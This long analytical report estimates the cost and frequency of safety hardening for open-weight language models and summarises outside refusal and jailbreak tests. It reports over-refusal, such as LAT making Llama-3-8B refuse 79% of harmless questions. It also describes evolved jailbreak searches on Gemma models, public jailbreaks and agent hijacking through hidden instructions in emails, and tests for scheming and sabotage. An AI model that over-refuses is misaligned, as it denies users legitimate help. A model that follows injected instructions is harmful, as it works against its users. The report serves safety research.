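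The cost of searching for a good learning rate grows quickly with the size of the model. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and each run used 256 H100s for 36 hours. The four runs took 36,864 H100-hours, or about $74,000 at their price. If they had known the best learning rate in advance, they would have needed only one run, at about $18,000.

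### Testing

Testing a small model can take as long as training it. In *Safety Mid-Training*, a full set of tests took one to two hours per checkpoint, compared with 1.5 hours for supervised fine-tuning. A developer who tests after every stage spends this time repeatedly. At the same rate, testing the twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints in Latif and colleagues' study of how safety changes during training would take 12 to 24 hours.

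Testing a hardened model takes additional time because the tester has to attack it. Muhamed and colleagues' basic attacks took about five minutes on an A100. A more thorough automated attack took 30 to 60 minutes, and a test of conversation quality took about 20 minutes per run. With Circuit Breakers, testing one setting could therefore take longer than the hour of training.

A fixed set of attacks may also miss weaknesses that a persistent attacker would find. Han and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model for each model they tested. This gives a more realistic result, but the tester must do another training run before learning whether the safety training worked.

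A whole project can take much more compute than the run that produces the final model. *Safety Mid-Training* used about 1,440 processor-hours, or 15 days on a four-processor workstation, while one of its supervised runs on a 4-billion-parameter model took about six processor-hours. Much of the difference comes from mid-training, reinforcement learning and comparisons that a research paper needs but a developer might skip. Even so, a developer who plans only for the final run will greatly underestimate the compute needed.

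### Lost usefulness

LAT made Llama-3-8B much less useful by causing it to refuse many harmless questions. Muhamed and colleagues tested the model before and after LAT on 250 such questions, counting partial refusals as refusals. The original model refused 13 of them (5.2%), and the LAT-trained model refused 198 (79.2%).

A developer who ran only ordinary capability tests could easily miss this damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 68.1% before LAT and 67.8% afterwards. Its score for conversation fell only from 7.89 to 7.52 out of 10.

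LAT did even more harm to two other models. Yi-1.5-9B fully answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions and received the lowest possible score for conversation, while Qwen3-8B answered none. The way Muhamed and colleagues searched for settings may be partly responsible, because they picked those with the lowest attack success rate, which can favour a broken model. But this doesn't explain the result on Llama-3, where they used an existing checkpoint.

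Hardening doesn't always cause over-refusal. RepBend increased the share of harmless questions that Llama-3-8B answered from 94.8% to 98.4%. But it lowered the model's MMLU score to 64.4%, the largest drop among the four defences on that model.

Training a model to resist disguised requests can cause similar problems. Gupta and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 11.5% to about 2% on one test by training the model on the most difficult prompts and safe answers. But the model also largely learned to refuse anything that resembled an attack. The share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 20–22% to 80–84% when the prompts looked like disguised attacks, and from 4.5% to 32% when they were plain.

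They then added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, paired with helpful answers. Over-refusal on such prompts fell to 49–51%, still more than twice the original rate, and the attack success rate rose to 5.1%. This step also required more data, because the model had to write another 12,000 answers to 3,000 harmless prompts.

Safety training can also damage unrelated skills. In one case, Han and colleagues found that supervised training lowered a model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by 28 percentage points. Their alternative, which trains the model on answers it writes during training, largely avoided such losses. It requires more computing because the model has to generate new answers at every step.

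Lost usefulness is hard to price because it may never appear as an expense for the developer. Users may just choose another model or download an older version. For open-weight models, the loss can also undermine the safety work, because an unnecessarily strict model gives even well-meaning users a reason to remove its refusals.

### The whole effort behind a release

Ettinger and colleagues give unusually detailed figures for an entire model. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 56 days from the start of training to testing, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. They put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. The breakdown below applies the same price to their figures for each part of the work.

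| Work on Olmo 3 32B | H100s | Time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,024 | 47 days | $2.3 million |
| Post-training, including tests | 1,024 | 9 days | $442,000 |
| Later reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think | 224 | 21 days | $226,000 |

The first two rows assume that the institute reserved the whole cluster throughout, though some jobs used only part of it. Post-training took 16% of the 56 days, a far larger share than the 0.3% of operations that *mSFT* calculates for OLMo 2 at the same size. One reason is that the Olmo 3 figure includes repeated runs, tests and lost time, which a formula for the final run leaves out. Olmo 3 Think's long reasoning also slows its reinforcement learning and its tests.

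The $2.75 million doesn't cover everything. The researchers developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger one, and they exclude major research from the 56 days. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* also reports that generating synthetic data for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million processor-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, while the main 56-day project took about 1.4 million. Frontier uses different processors, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but preparing the data was clearly a large part of the work.

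Only a small part of this effort went into teaching refusals. The CoCoNot safety dataset makes up about 0.5% of the supervised examples. Adding a few thousand safety examples to an already planned run takes very little extra computing. A developer that adds them after the model is finished has to pay for a separate run and test the model again. The Olmo 3 cost breakdown doesn't give separate figures for safety data, safety training or safety tests, so we can't calculate their share of the $442,000.

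An established developer can save on some of these costs by reusing earlier work. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI removed dangerous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data with filters it had already built for GPT-4o. It also used its latest existing safety datasets and training methods. A new developer would have to build or obtain all of these first.

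OpenAI then took on an expense that many developers avoid. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company deliberately trained versions of the larger model to be dangerous in biology and chemistry, and in cyberattacks. It wanted to know what a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power could achieve after release. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either area.

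These tests used a nearly finished checkpoint, which OpenAI considered similar enough in capability to the final one. Testing before training ends saves time. This is reasonable for measuring capabilities but riskier for measuring refusals, which can change noticeably in the last stages of training.

People are another major cost. In 2024, Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle for its small Phi-3 models, described in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024). The company prepared safety data, trained the model, ran standard tests and then had a red team, a group of specialists who try to make a model misbehave, look for further weaknesses. It used the findings to improve the data and repeated the process several times. The cycle significantly reduced harmful answers, though Haider and colleagues caution that the models still had the usual limitations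 of language models.

The paper credits 31 people, including 17 on the red team and 12 on the team that built the model. If each had spent just one 40-hour week on the project, they would have worked 1,240 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost $124,000, more than 4,000 times the price of a LAT run. The contributor list doesn't include hours worked, and the Olmo 3 cost estimate excludes salaries.

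## How often does the cost recur, and for whom?

Developers of leading open-weight models release a new version every two to three months, so they repeat the safety work a few times a year. Most versions update an existing base model, and a completely new base appears roughly once a year. Other people upload about 200 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models every day, so a hosting platform that wanted to harden every upload would have to do this work continuously.

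### Release dates

Z.ai and Moonshot AI have released models most regularly. The dates up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI's model data, and the later ones are launch dates.

| Model | Date | Days since previous version | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | | Older GLM base |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 | Probably the same |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 51 | New |
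| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 55 | Probably GLM-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 | Probably GLM-5 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 46 to 76 | Probably GLM-5 |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | 84 to 114 | GLM-5, adapted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | | K2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 | Probably K2, trained further |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 | Probably K2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 87 | New |
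| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 99 | K3 |

Z.ai took 419 days to go from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.4, an average of 70 days per version. Moonshot averaged 88 days, and each interval was longer than the one before.

Developers sometimes launch a model without releasing its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Z.ai had not yet published the weights of GLM-5.4 when it launched the model.

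DeepSeek's releases are less regular. The company released R1 in January 2025, an updated R1 on 28 May and V3.2 on 1 December, with other versions in between. V4 first appeared as a preview, with the full release due in mid-July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz.

Alibaba's schedule is harder to summarise because each Qwen generation contains many models, some available only through Alibaba's own service. Epoch AI lists an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in July 2025, hosted Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026 and several Qwen 3.6 models in March and April. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on 19 July. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company has released more than 460 open models, an average of about three a week over the three years since the first Qwen release.

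Anyone who tests models from every developer has much less time between releases than any single developer does. In July 2026, Tencent released Hy3 on the 2nd, Thinking Machines released Inkling on the 15th, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on the 19th. Compressed copies add to the number of models to test. Tencent released its own compressed versions of Hy3 within eleven days of the original (lvwerra, 2026, *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report*).

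### Updates and new base models

Kimi K3 required new pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a new architecture, so it could not simply reuse K2's weights. By contrast, The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes K3.1 Pro as an upgraded K3 that Moonshot made with much more computing power after pretraining.

Some other cases are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 each took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, as we would expect if GLM-4.7 reused GLM-4.6's pretraining. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5 is 38% higher than for K2 Thinking, so Moonshot probably continued pretraining the older base model instead of starting again.

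GLM-5.4 shows that an update can still change how a model works internally. Z.ai adapted the trained GLM-5 to run 28 of its layers twice. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this change added about 10% to the total training cost, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, 2026). Hardening that depends on the activations in those layers would need retesting, because the second pass changes those activations.

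A developer can also update a model by going back to its base model and repeating everything after pretraining, including the refusal training. The old examples and settings are more likely to work than they would on a new base, so the developer mainly saves on trial runs.

Z.ai expects to change its base again in December 2026 with the launch of GLM-5.5, according to 吕 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*). The new model would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the present base. Z.ai has promised to publish GLM-5.4's weights once it finishes hardening the model, but has set no date. If the hardening takes more than a few weeks, GLM-5.5 could launch first.

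### How many derivatives there are

In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), a paper from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. Of these, 1,253 came from Llama-3.2-1B, 562 from Qwen3-1.7B, 549 from a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 324 from Gemma 3 1B. The total excludes 51 merges and 511 compressed copies of the same four models.

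Size alone does not determine how many derivatives a model has. Han and Takahashi found 3,353 for Llama-3.1-8B, more than for the four small models combined, but only 132 for Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen model is much newer and costs more to fine-tune. These counts rely on what uploaders declare, so they miss derivatives with no named parent.

Whole families are far larger. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Derivatives also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found sprawling lineages that varied widely in size.

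Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number. Different definitions of a derivative may explain much of the gap. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025 more than 113,000 models used Qwen as their base, while over 200,000 carried a Qwen tag, which is weaker evidence that a model was built from Qwen's weights.

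The broadest count covers all public model repositories on the platform. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,500 on 28 February 2026, of which 733,656 had been created in roughly the previous 180 days, or about 4,000 a day. The total includes image and speech models, and some repositories contain no model.

Most of these uploads attract little interest. Wu and colleagues found that half of the 1.9 million older repositories contained at least 300 mebibytes of files, and only 66,909 of those had two or more likes. The size filter suits a study of popularity but would be a poor way to choose models for safety checks, because an adapter smaller than 300 mebibytes can still weaken a model's refusals.

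Downloads are even more concentrated. According to theCUBE Research, there were 2.96 million repositories by August, and about 44,000 of them (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* uses a much lower bar, counting a derivative as meaningful if it has more than five downloads.

### The developer's workload

A developer on Z.ai's average schedule releases a version every 70 days, or about five a year. All the post-training and testing of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took nine days on 1,024 processors, which would be 13% of that interval. Most of those nine days went to abilities other than safety.

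The recent delays between launching a model and publishing its weights are similar in length. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch. Z.ai promised a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 and kept to it, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. These delays do not include safety work done before launch, such as Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. They may also have a commercial purpose. Xataka suggests that safety gives Z.ai an official reason to make people pay for the model before they can download it.

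Repeated testing and fixing could take much longer than either gap. Suppose one round of data preparation, training, testing and attacks by experts takes two weeks. Three rounds would take 42 days, which is shorter than even Z.ai's shortest interval of 51 days. Five rounds would take 70 days, which is as long as an average interval and longer than a short one. If each round takes one week, five rounds would take only 35 days.

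Computing would be a small part of the cost. One run of LAT, the slowest of the four hardening methods, would cost about $3,750 for a trillion-parameter model, by the rough estimate in the previous section. Running it at three settings on each of five versions a year would cost about $56,000. Even if each run cost three times as much for a model the size of Kimi K3, the yearly total would be under $170,000.

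Staff would cost far more than computing. The earlier estimate for one round, a week's work by a team the size of Phi-3's, was $124,000, so three rounds for each of five versions a year would cost $1.86 million. Nobody has published the hours a round takes, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but computing would be the larger expense only if the estimate were more than ten times too high.

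A developer can also overlap the work by having one team prepare the next version while another tests the current one. This lets a 70-day safety process keep up with releases 50 days apart. But lessons from one version may arrive too late for the next and help only the version after that.

Alibaba has a different problem because it releases about 150 models a year. Two hours of automated testing per model would take only 300 hours of machine time, but a single red team that spent a week on each model would need nearly three years. Many of these models are compressed copies or unfinished base models, so Alibaba could reasonably test them less. Still, a large developer is likely to run short of skilled testers well before it runs short of money for computing.

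### Retraining someone else's model

Two outside groups retrained DeepSeek-R1 after its release in January 2025. Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1 in April, about three months after the release, and Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September, after about eight months.

The two groups wanted partly opposite results, so neither could have saved the other much work by finishing first. Microsoft wanted its version to give fewer harmful answers and to answer political questions that the original avoided. Huawei and Zhejiang University wanted theirs to avoid politically sensitive subjects more reliably.

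By the time DeepSeek-R1-Safe appeared, DeepSeek had already updated R1 in May and released V3.1 in August. The retrained model came out almost four months after the R1 update. Microsoft built MAI-DS-R1 on the January version of R1, which was still current when MAI-DS-R1 came out in April, but DeepSeek updated R1 only about six weeks later.

Computing probably accounts for little of the three months Microsoft took. The company used about 110,000 safety examples from the public Tülu 3 dataset and about 350,000 multilingual examples of its own. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 230 hours on one A100 GPU, which would cost about $460 at $2 an hour. Examples four times as long would cost roughly $1,800.

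These figures cover only the arithmetic of one ideal run. Ordinary training at 16 bytes per parameter would need about 134 A100s just to hold R1's weights and the adjustments and running averages that training stores alongside them. Huawei said it used 1,000 of its Ascend processors, but we can't work out how long they ran from that number alone. The two groups could have spent the rest of the delay on writing examples, failed runs, testing or other priorities. They may also have started work some time after DeepSeek released R1, so three and eight months are upper limits on how long the retraining took.

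With today's release schedules, the same delays would leave an outsider further behind. Three months is longer than Z.ai's average interval between releases, so a retrained GLM model would typically appear after Z.ai had released the next version. In eight months, Z.ai would release about three newer versions and Moonshot two. Users would have to choose between the extra safety training and the newer model's abilities.

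A small company that adapts an 8-billion-parameter derivative doesn't need many processors, but Han and Takahashi point out that it may lack the original training recipe or the budget to repeat the full safety training. A developer retraining a flagship model is usually limited first by access to enough machines, and then by the time left before the next release. For a small model, the limits are more likely to be expertise and testing.

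### The platform's workload

The table estimates how much computing time Hugging Face would need to harden every derivative itself. The four trained defences from the previous section take 1 to 15 A100-hours per run on a model of about 8 billion parameters, while Muhamed and colleagues' direct edit of the weights takes about two minutes. The table multiplies these times by several model counts, assuming one successful run per model and no testing.

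| Models to harden | Number | A100-hours at 1 hour each | At 15 hours each | At 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of four small models | 2,700 | 2,700 | 40,500 | 90 |
| Derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 3,353 | 50,295 | 112 |
| Most-downloaded 1.5% of the platform | 44,000 | 44,000 | 660,000 | 1,467 |
| One year of new Qwen derivatives | 71,000 | 71,000 | 1.1 million | 2,367 |
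| One year of all new repositories | 1.46 million | 1.46 million | 21.9 million | 48,667 |

At $2 an hour, training the 2,700 small derivatives would cost $5,400 to $81,000, compared with $180 for the edit. The training figures are probably several times too high, because these models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The second row, where training would cost about $6,700 to $101,000, fits the measured run times better.

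Training even a year of Qwen derivatives would cost at most about $2.1 million, or $142,000 with the fastest method. Only the last row reaches tens of millions of dollars, and it counts every image model and empty repository as an 8-billion-parameter language model. Costs would be higher for very large models, or if the platform had to search for settings. Trying three settings for each model would triple the training time.

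Testing 2,700 derivatives would take at least twelve times as long as editing them. Muhamed and colleagues' tests take about 25 minutes per model, or 55 to 85 minutes with their more thorough attack, for a total of 1,125 to 3,825 hours.

Testing time also shrinks the speed advantage of editing over training. A two-minute edit is 30 times faster than a one-hour training run, but if both need 85 minutes of testing, the whole process is only 1.7 times faster. Compared with the 15-hour method, the advantage falls from 450 times to about 11 times. A platform could save more time by developing a quicker reliable test than by shortening the edit from two minutes to one.

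Reviewers would become the limit even sooner. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing 195 new Qwen derivatives a day would take 32.5 hours, the daily work of about four people. Reviewing 4,000 uploads a day would take more than 80 people. At $100 an hour, each review would cost about $17, compared with $2 for the one-hour training run and seven cents for the edit.

Reading the documentation would not remove the need for tests. Han and Takahashi used keywords to narrow the small-model derivatives to 1,298, then had a language model check their descriptions. Only 147 mentioned safety measures or intentions. Some such descriptions are of models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. Han and Takahashi conclude that these descriptions are a poor guide to how much a safety patch will help.

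A platform could start with the 44,000 repositories that account for almost all downloads. Hardening them would cost between $88,000 and $1.3 million at the table's training times, or about $2,900 with the edit, not counting testing. This would protect people who download popular models without thinking about safety. Someone looking for a model that answers harmful requests could still choose one from the other 98.5% of repositories.

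## Do developers repeat safety training at each release?

Developers of leading open-weight models appear to train each new release to refuse straightforward harmful requests. They publish little about their safety training, so most of the evidence comes from tests of the finished models. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, six recent open models from five developers all scored at least 98.5%. The models differ far more on harder tests.

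### What developers disclose

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing any results on its safeguards, as CAISI noted when it tested the model. The company also published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Z.ai's model card for the next version, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 capability benchmarks and none on refusals. The company says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai therefore repeated or extended post-training, the stage in which developers normally teach refusals, but it doesn't say how much of that work concerned safety.

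The American company Thinking Machines Lab disclosed more about its first open model, Inkling. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests for flattery, manipulation, deception and sabotage, and for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The company also admits that Inkling sometimes complies with requests on harmful topics when they are worded indirectly or framed as role-play. It says little about training, only that it "applied mitigations" before release. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the card is much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Unlike the published Olmo 3 data, neither card gives outsiders enough information to repeat the safety training or estimate its cost.

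The Inkling card also compares nine models on refusals. One of its tests, FORTRESS, includes both adversarial and harmless prompts. The figures below are percentages, and higher is better. A low score in the last column means the model refuses many harmless requests.

| Model | Weights | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
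| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 98.7 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 99.8 | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 99.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 98.5 | 82.4 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 98.0 | 65.2 | 98.0 |

The StrongREJECT scores are all within two percentage points of each other. They suggest that every developer in the table trained its model to refuse harmful requests, because a base model without that training complies with many of them. These scores don't show how well the refusals withstand adversarial prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as Inkling on StrongREJECT but scored less than half as high on the adversarial FORTRESS prompts.

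Thinking Machines competes with the other companies in the table, so independent results would be more convincing. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 withstood automated attacks much better than the three open models. It attributes part of the gap to what models expose in their written reasoning. Ubicloud adds that dedicated independent safety studies of open models barely exist. One of the few, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2 ...* (Ma, 2026), had compared one of Alibaba's open models with closed ones six months earlier.

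### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web doesn't give the number of tasks, so it is hard to judge how reliable GLM-5.2's zero refusal rate is.

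A test by CAISI seems to contradict this. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round refusals, and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its responses tended to contain less relevant detail than they did without a jailbreak.

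However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each. The tasks were not framed as openly malicious, so the model's refusals seem to depend more on the user's stated purpose than on what the work could be used for. This would also explain SaferAI's result if its tasks were similarly neutral.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models.

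These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any separate filters their developers run. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters, as someone who had downloaded the weights could. This fairly compares what someone can obtain from each model, but filters may account for part of the American models' lead. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so someone who removed them could get more help than these tests found.

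GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, a risk to its own users. An attacker hides instructions in material such as an email or a calendar event, and the model follows them instead of the user's instructions. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood more rounds of automated attacks than the other open models, though fewer than the closed American ones.

### Are later versions safer?

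Kimi K2.6 was harder to misuse than its predecessor, K2.5. It scored 65.6% on the adversarial FORTRESS prompts, up from 54.1%, and 97.2% on the harmless ones, down from 98.3%. Moonshot improved the model's refusals without making it much stricter on harmless requests, either through new safety training or as a side effect of other changes.

Google's Gemma models provide a longer series with a less regular trend. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested one chat model from each of four generations, released between 2024 and 2026. For each model, a program started with 400 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and repeatedly altered and recombined them. For each of 288 combinations of attack style and type of harm, it kept only the prompt that drew the most harmful response, which kept the search from converging on a single kind of attack.

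The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored the responses. Mitra counted an attack as successful only if the response was harmful and not a refusal. The program ran three 200-round searches on each model, each with a different random seed. The rates in the table are percentages. For evolved prompts, they are averages over the three searches, with standard deviations for the attack success rate. Mitra ran the original prompts only once on each model.

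| Model | Parameters | Attack success, original prompts | Attack success, evolved prompts | Not refused, evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2 | 21.3 ± 3.7 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2 | 19.0 ± 10.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3 | 33.7 ± 1.3 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6 | 12.3 ± 4.2 | 33.9 |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in every search, with attack success rates of 32.9% to 35.2%, compared with 9.7% to 30.6% for Gemma 2. Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3 in every search, with rates of 7.5% to 14.8%.

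Three searches per model are too few to show that such a difference is statistically significant. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Even if all three results for one model exceed all three for the other, that division and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first version of Mitra's paper reported p-values of about 0.03, but the November 2026 version withdraws them because they came from a programming error.

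Running five searches per model instead of three would lower the smallest possible p-value to 2 in 252, or 0.008. The two extra searches would take about eight hours per model. But each new seed would only repeat the search on the same model that Google trained. Each generation is represented by a single model, and the models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so more searches could not show why one is safer than another.

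The original prompts provide better evidence that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2. Gemma 3 gave harmful responses to about 45 of the 400 prompts, compared with about 21 for Gemma 2. If we treat the prompts as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons. These counts still depend on the judge model. When Mitra had a larger Llama model check 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful, the larger model agreed on 34.

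The models' weak points also changed between generations. For cybercrime, the attack success rate on evolved prompts rose from 47% in Gemma 2 to 83% in Gemma 3, then fell to 2% in Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 17% to 80%, then fell to 53%, leaving one large weakness in Gemma 4, the safest generation.

Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3, the first Gemma model to have it, disrupted refusals that Google had trained on text, though Gemma 4 also accepts images. Changes in the training data or recipe could explain the decline equally well, and a more capable model may give the search more harmful answers to find. Gemma 3 gave harmful responses to only about one in nine of the original prompts, so the decline doesn't suggest that Google skipped safety training. Repeating the training apparently did not produce the same result each time.

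Mitra also took the prompts evolved against each generation and tried them on the other three, where only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. On Gemma 3, prompts from other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for prompts evolved on Gemma 3 itself. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with attacks saved from earlier models would have missed most of its weakness. Each replay took about eight minutes, compared with four hours for a new search, so a developer short of time has an obvious reason to reuse old prompts.

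### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the decision to release Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company's own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks in which the model uses tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. On all of these tests, the two models did about as well as other open-weight models.

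Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become. According to the model card, it tested variants with suppressed refusals. Casper and colleagues found that developers of open models rarely report such tests.

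Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This standard is sensible for a single release, since anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download the others. But it depends on what other developers have released. If one publishes a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the next can publish a similar model and truthfully claim to have added little risk. The company considers the comparison insufficient, and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

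The safety work's effect on the timetable is less clear. Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on the day it launched the model, 15 July 2026. According to Willison, it held back Inkling-Small and promised the weights once testing was complete. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 30 July, 15 days later. The company had not said that the remaining tests concerned safety, so part of the delay may have had other causes.

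Thinking Machines proposes releasing more capable models in stages. It could start with options such as monitored access through a programming interface, fine-tuning on its own servers or access for vetted defenders, then release the weights when the evidence supports it. The company says these stages have to move quickly because what defenders learn from one model soon becomes outdated.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

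Z.ai gave safety as its reason for delaying GLM-5.3's weights. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reports. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, confirms that Z.ai added the two weeks because of the model's cyber capabilities. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights three days after giving subscribers access, Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.

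The delay may have been slightly shorter than two weeks. IT之家 dates the announcement of the weights to the evening of 28 August, but *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian company noze, dates their publication to 25 August. Both dates could be right if Z.ai uploaded the files three days before announcing them.

Vetted security partners took part in the safety evaluation during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate security testing, eWeek reports. The model card doesn't include refusal scores, so outsiders can't tell from Z.ai's own results whether the safeguards changed the downloadable weights or only the company's hosted service.

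The delay may have been necessary because the model's cyber capability grew faster than its safeguards. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios, but the company writes in the model card that this capability grew faster than expected as post-training expanded. The largest gains were in turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. A developer that discovers such an ability late in training has little time to train the model to refuse requests for it.

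Z.ai also put a safety condition in the GLM-5.3 licence. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before offering the model to others as a hosted service. The condition doesn't cover smaller hosts, anyone running the model privately, or GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai published at the same time under a standard open licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times, according to noze.

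### Why safeguards remain weak

Developers may find strong safeguards too expensive or lack the time to build them. They may also care more about other things, or see little point in protections that users can remove.

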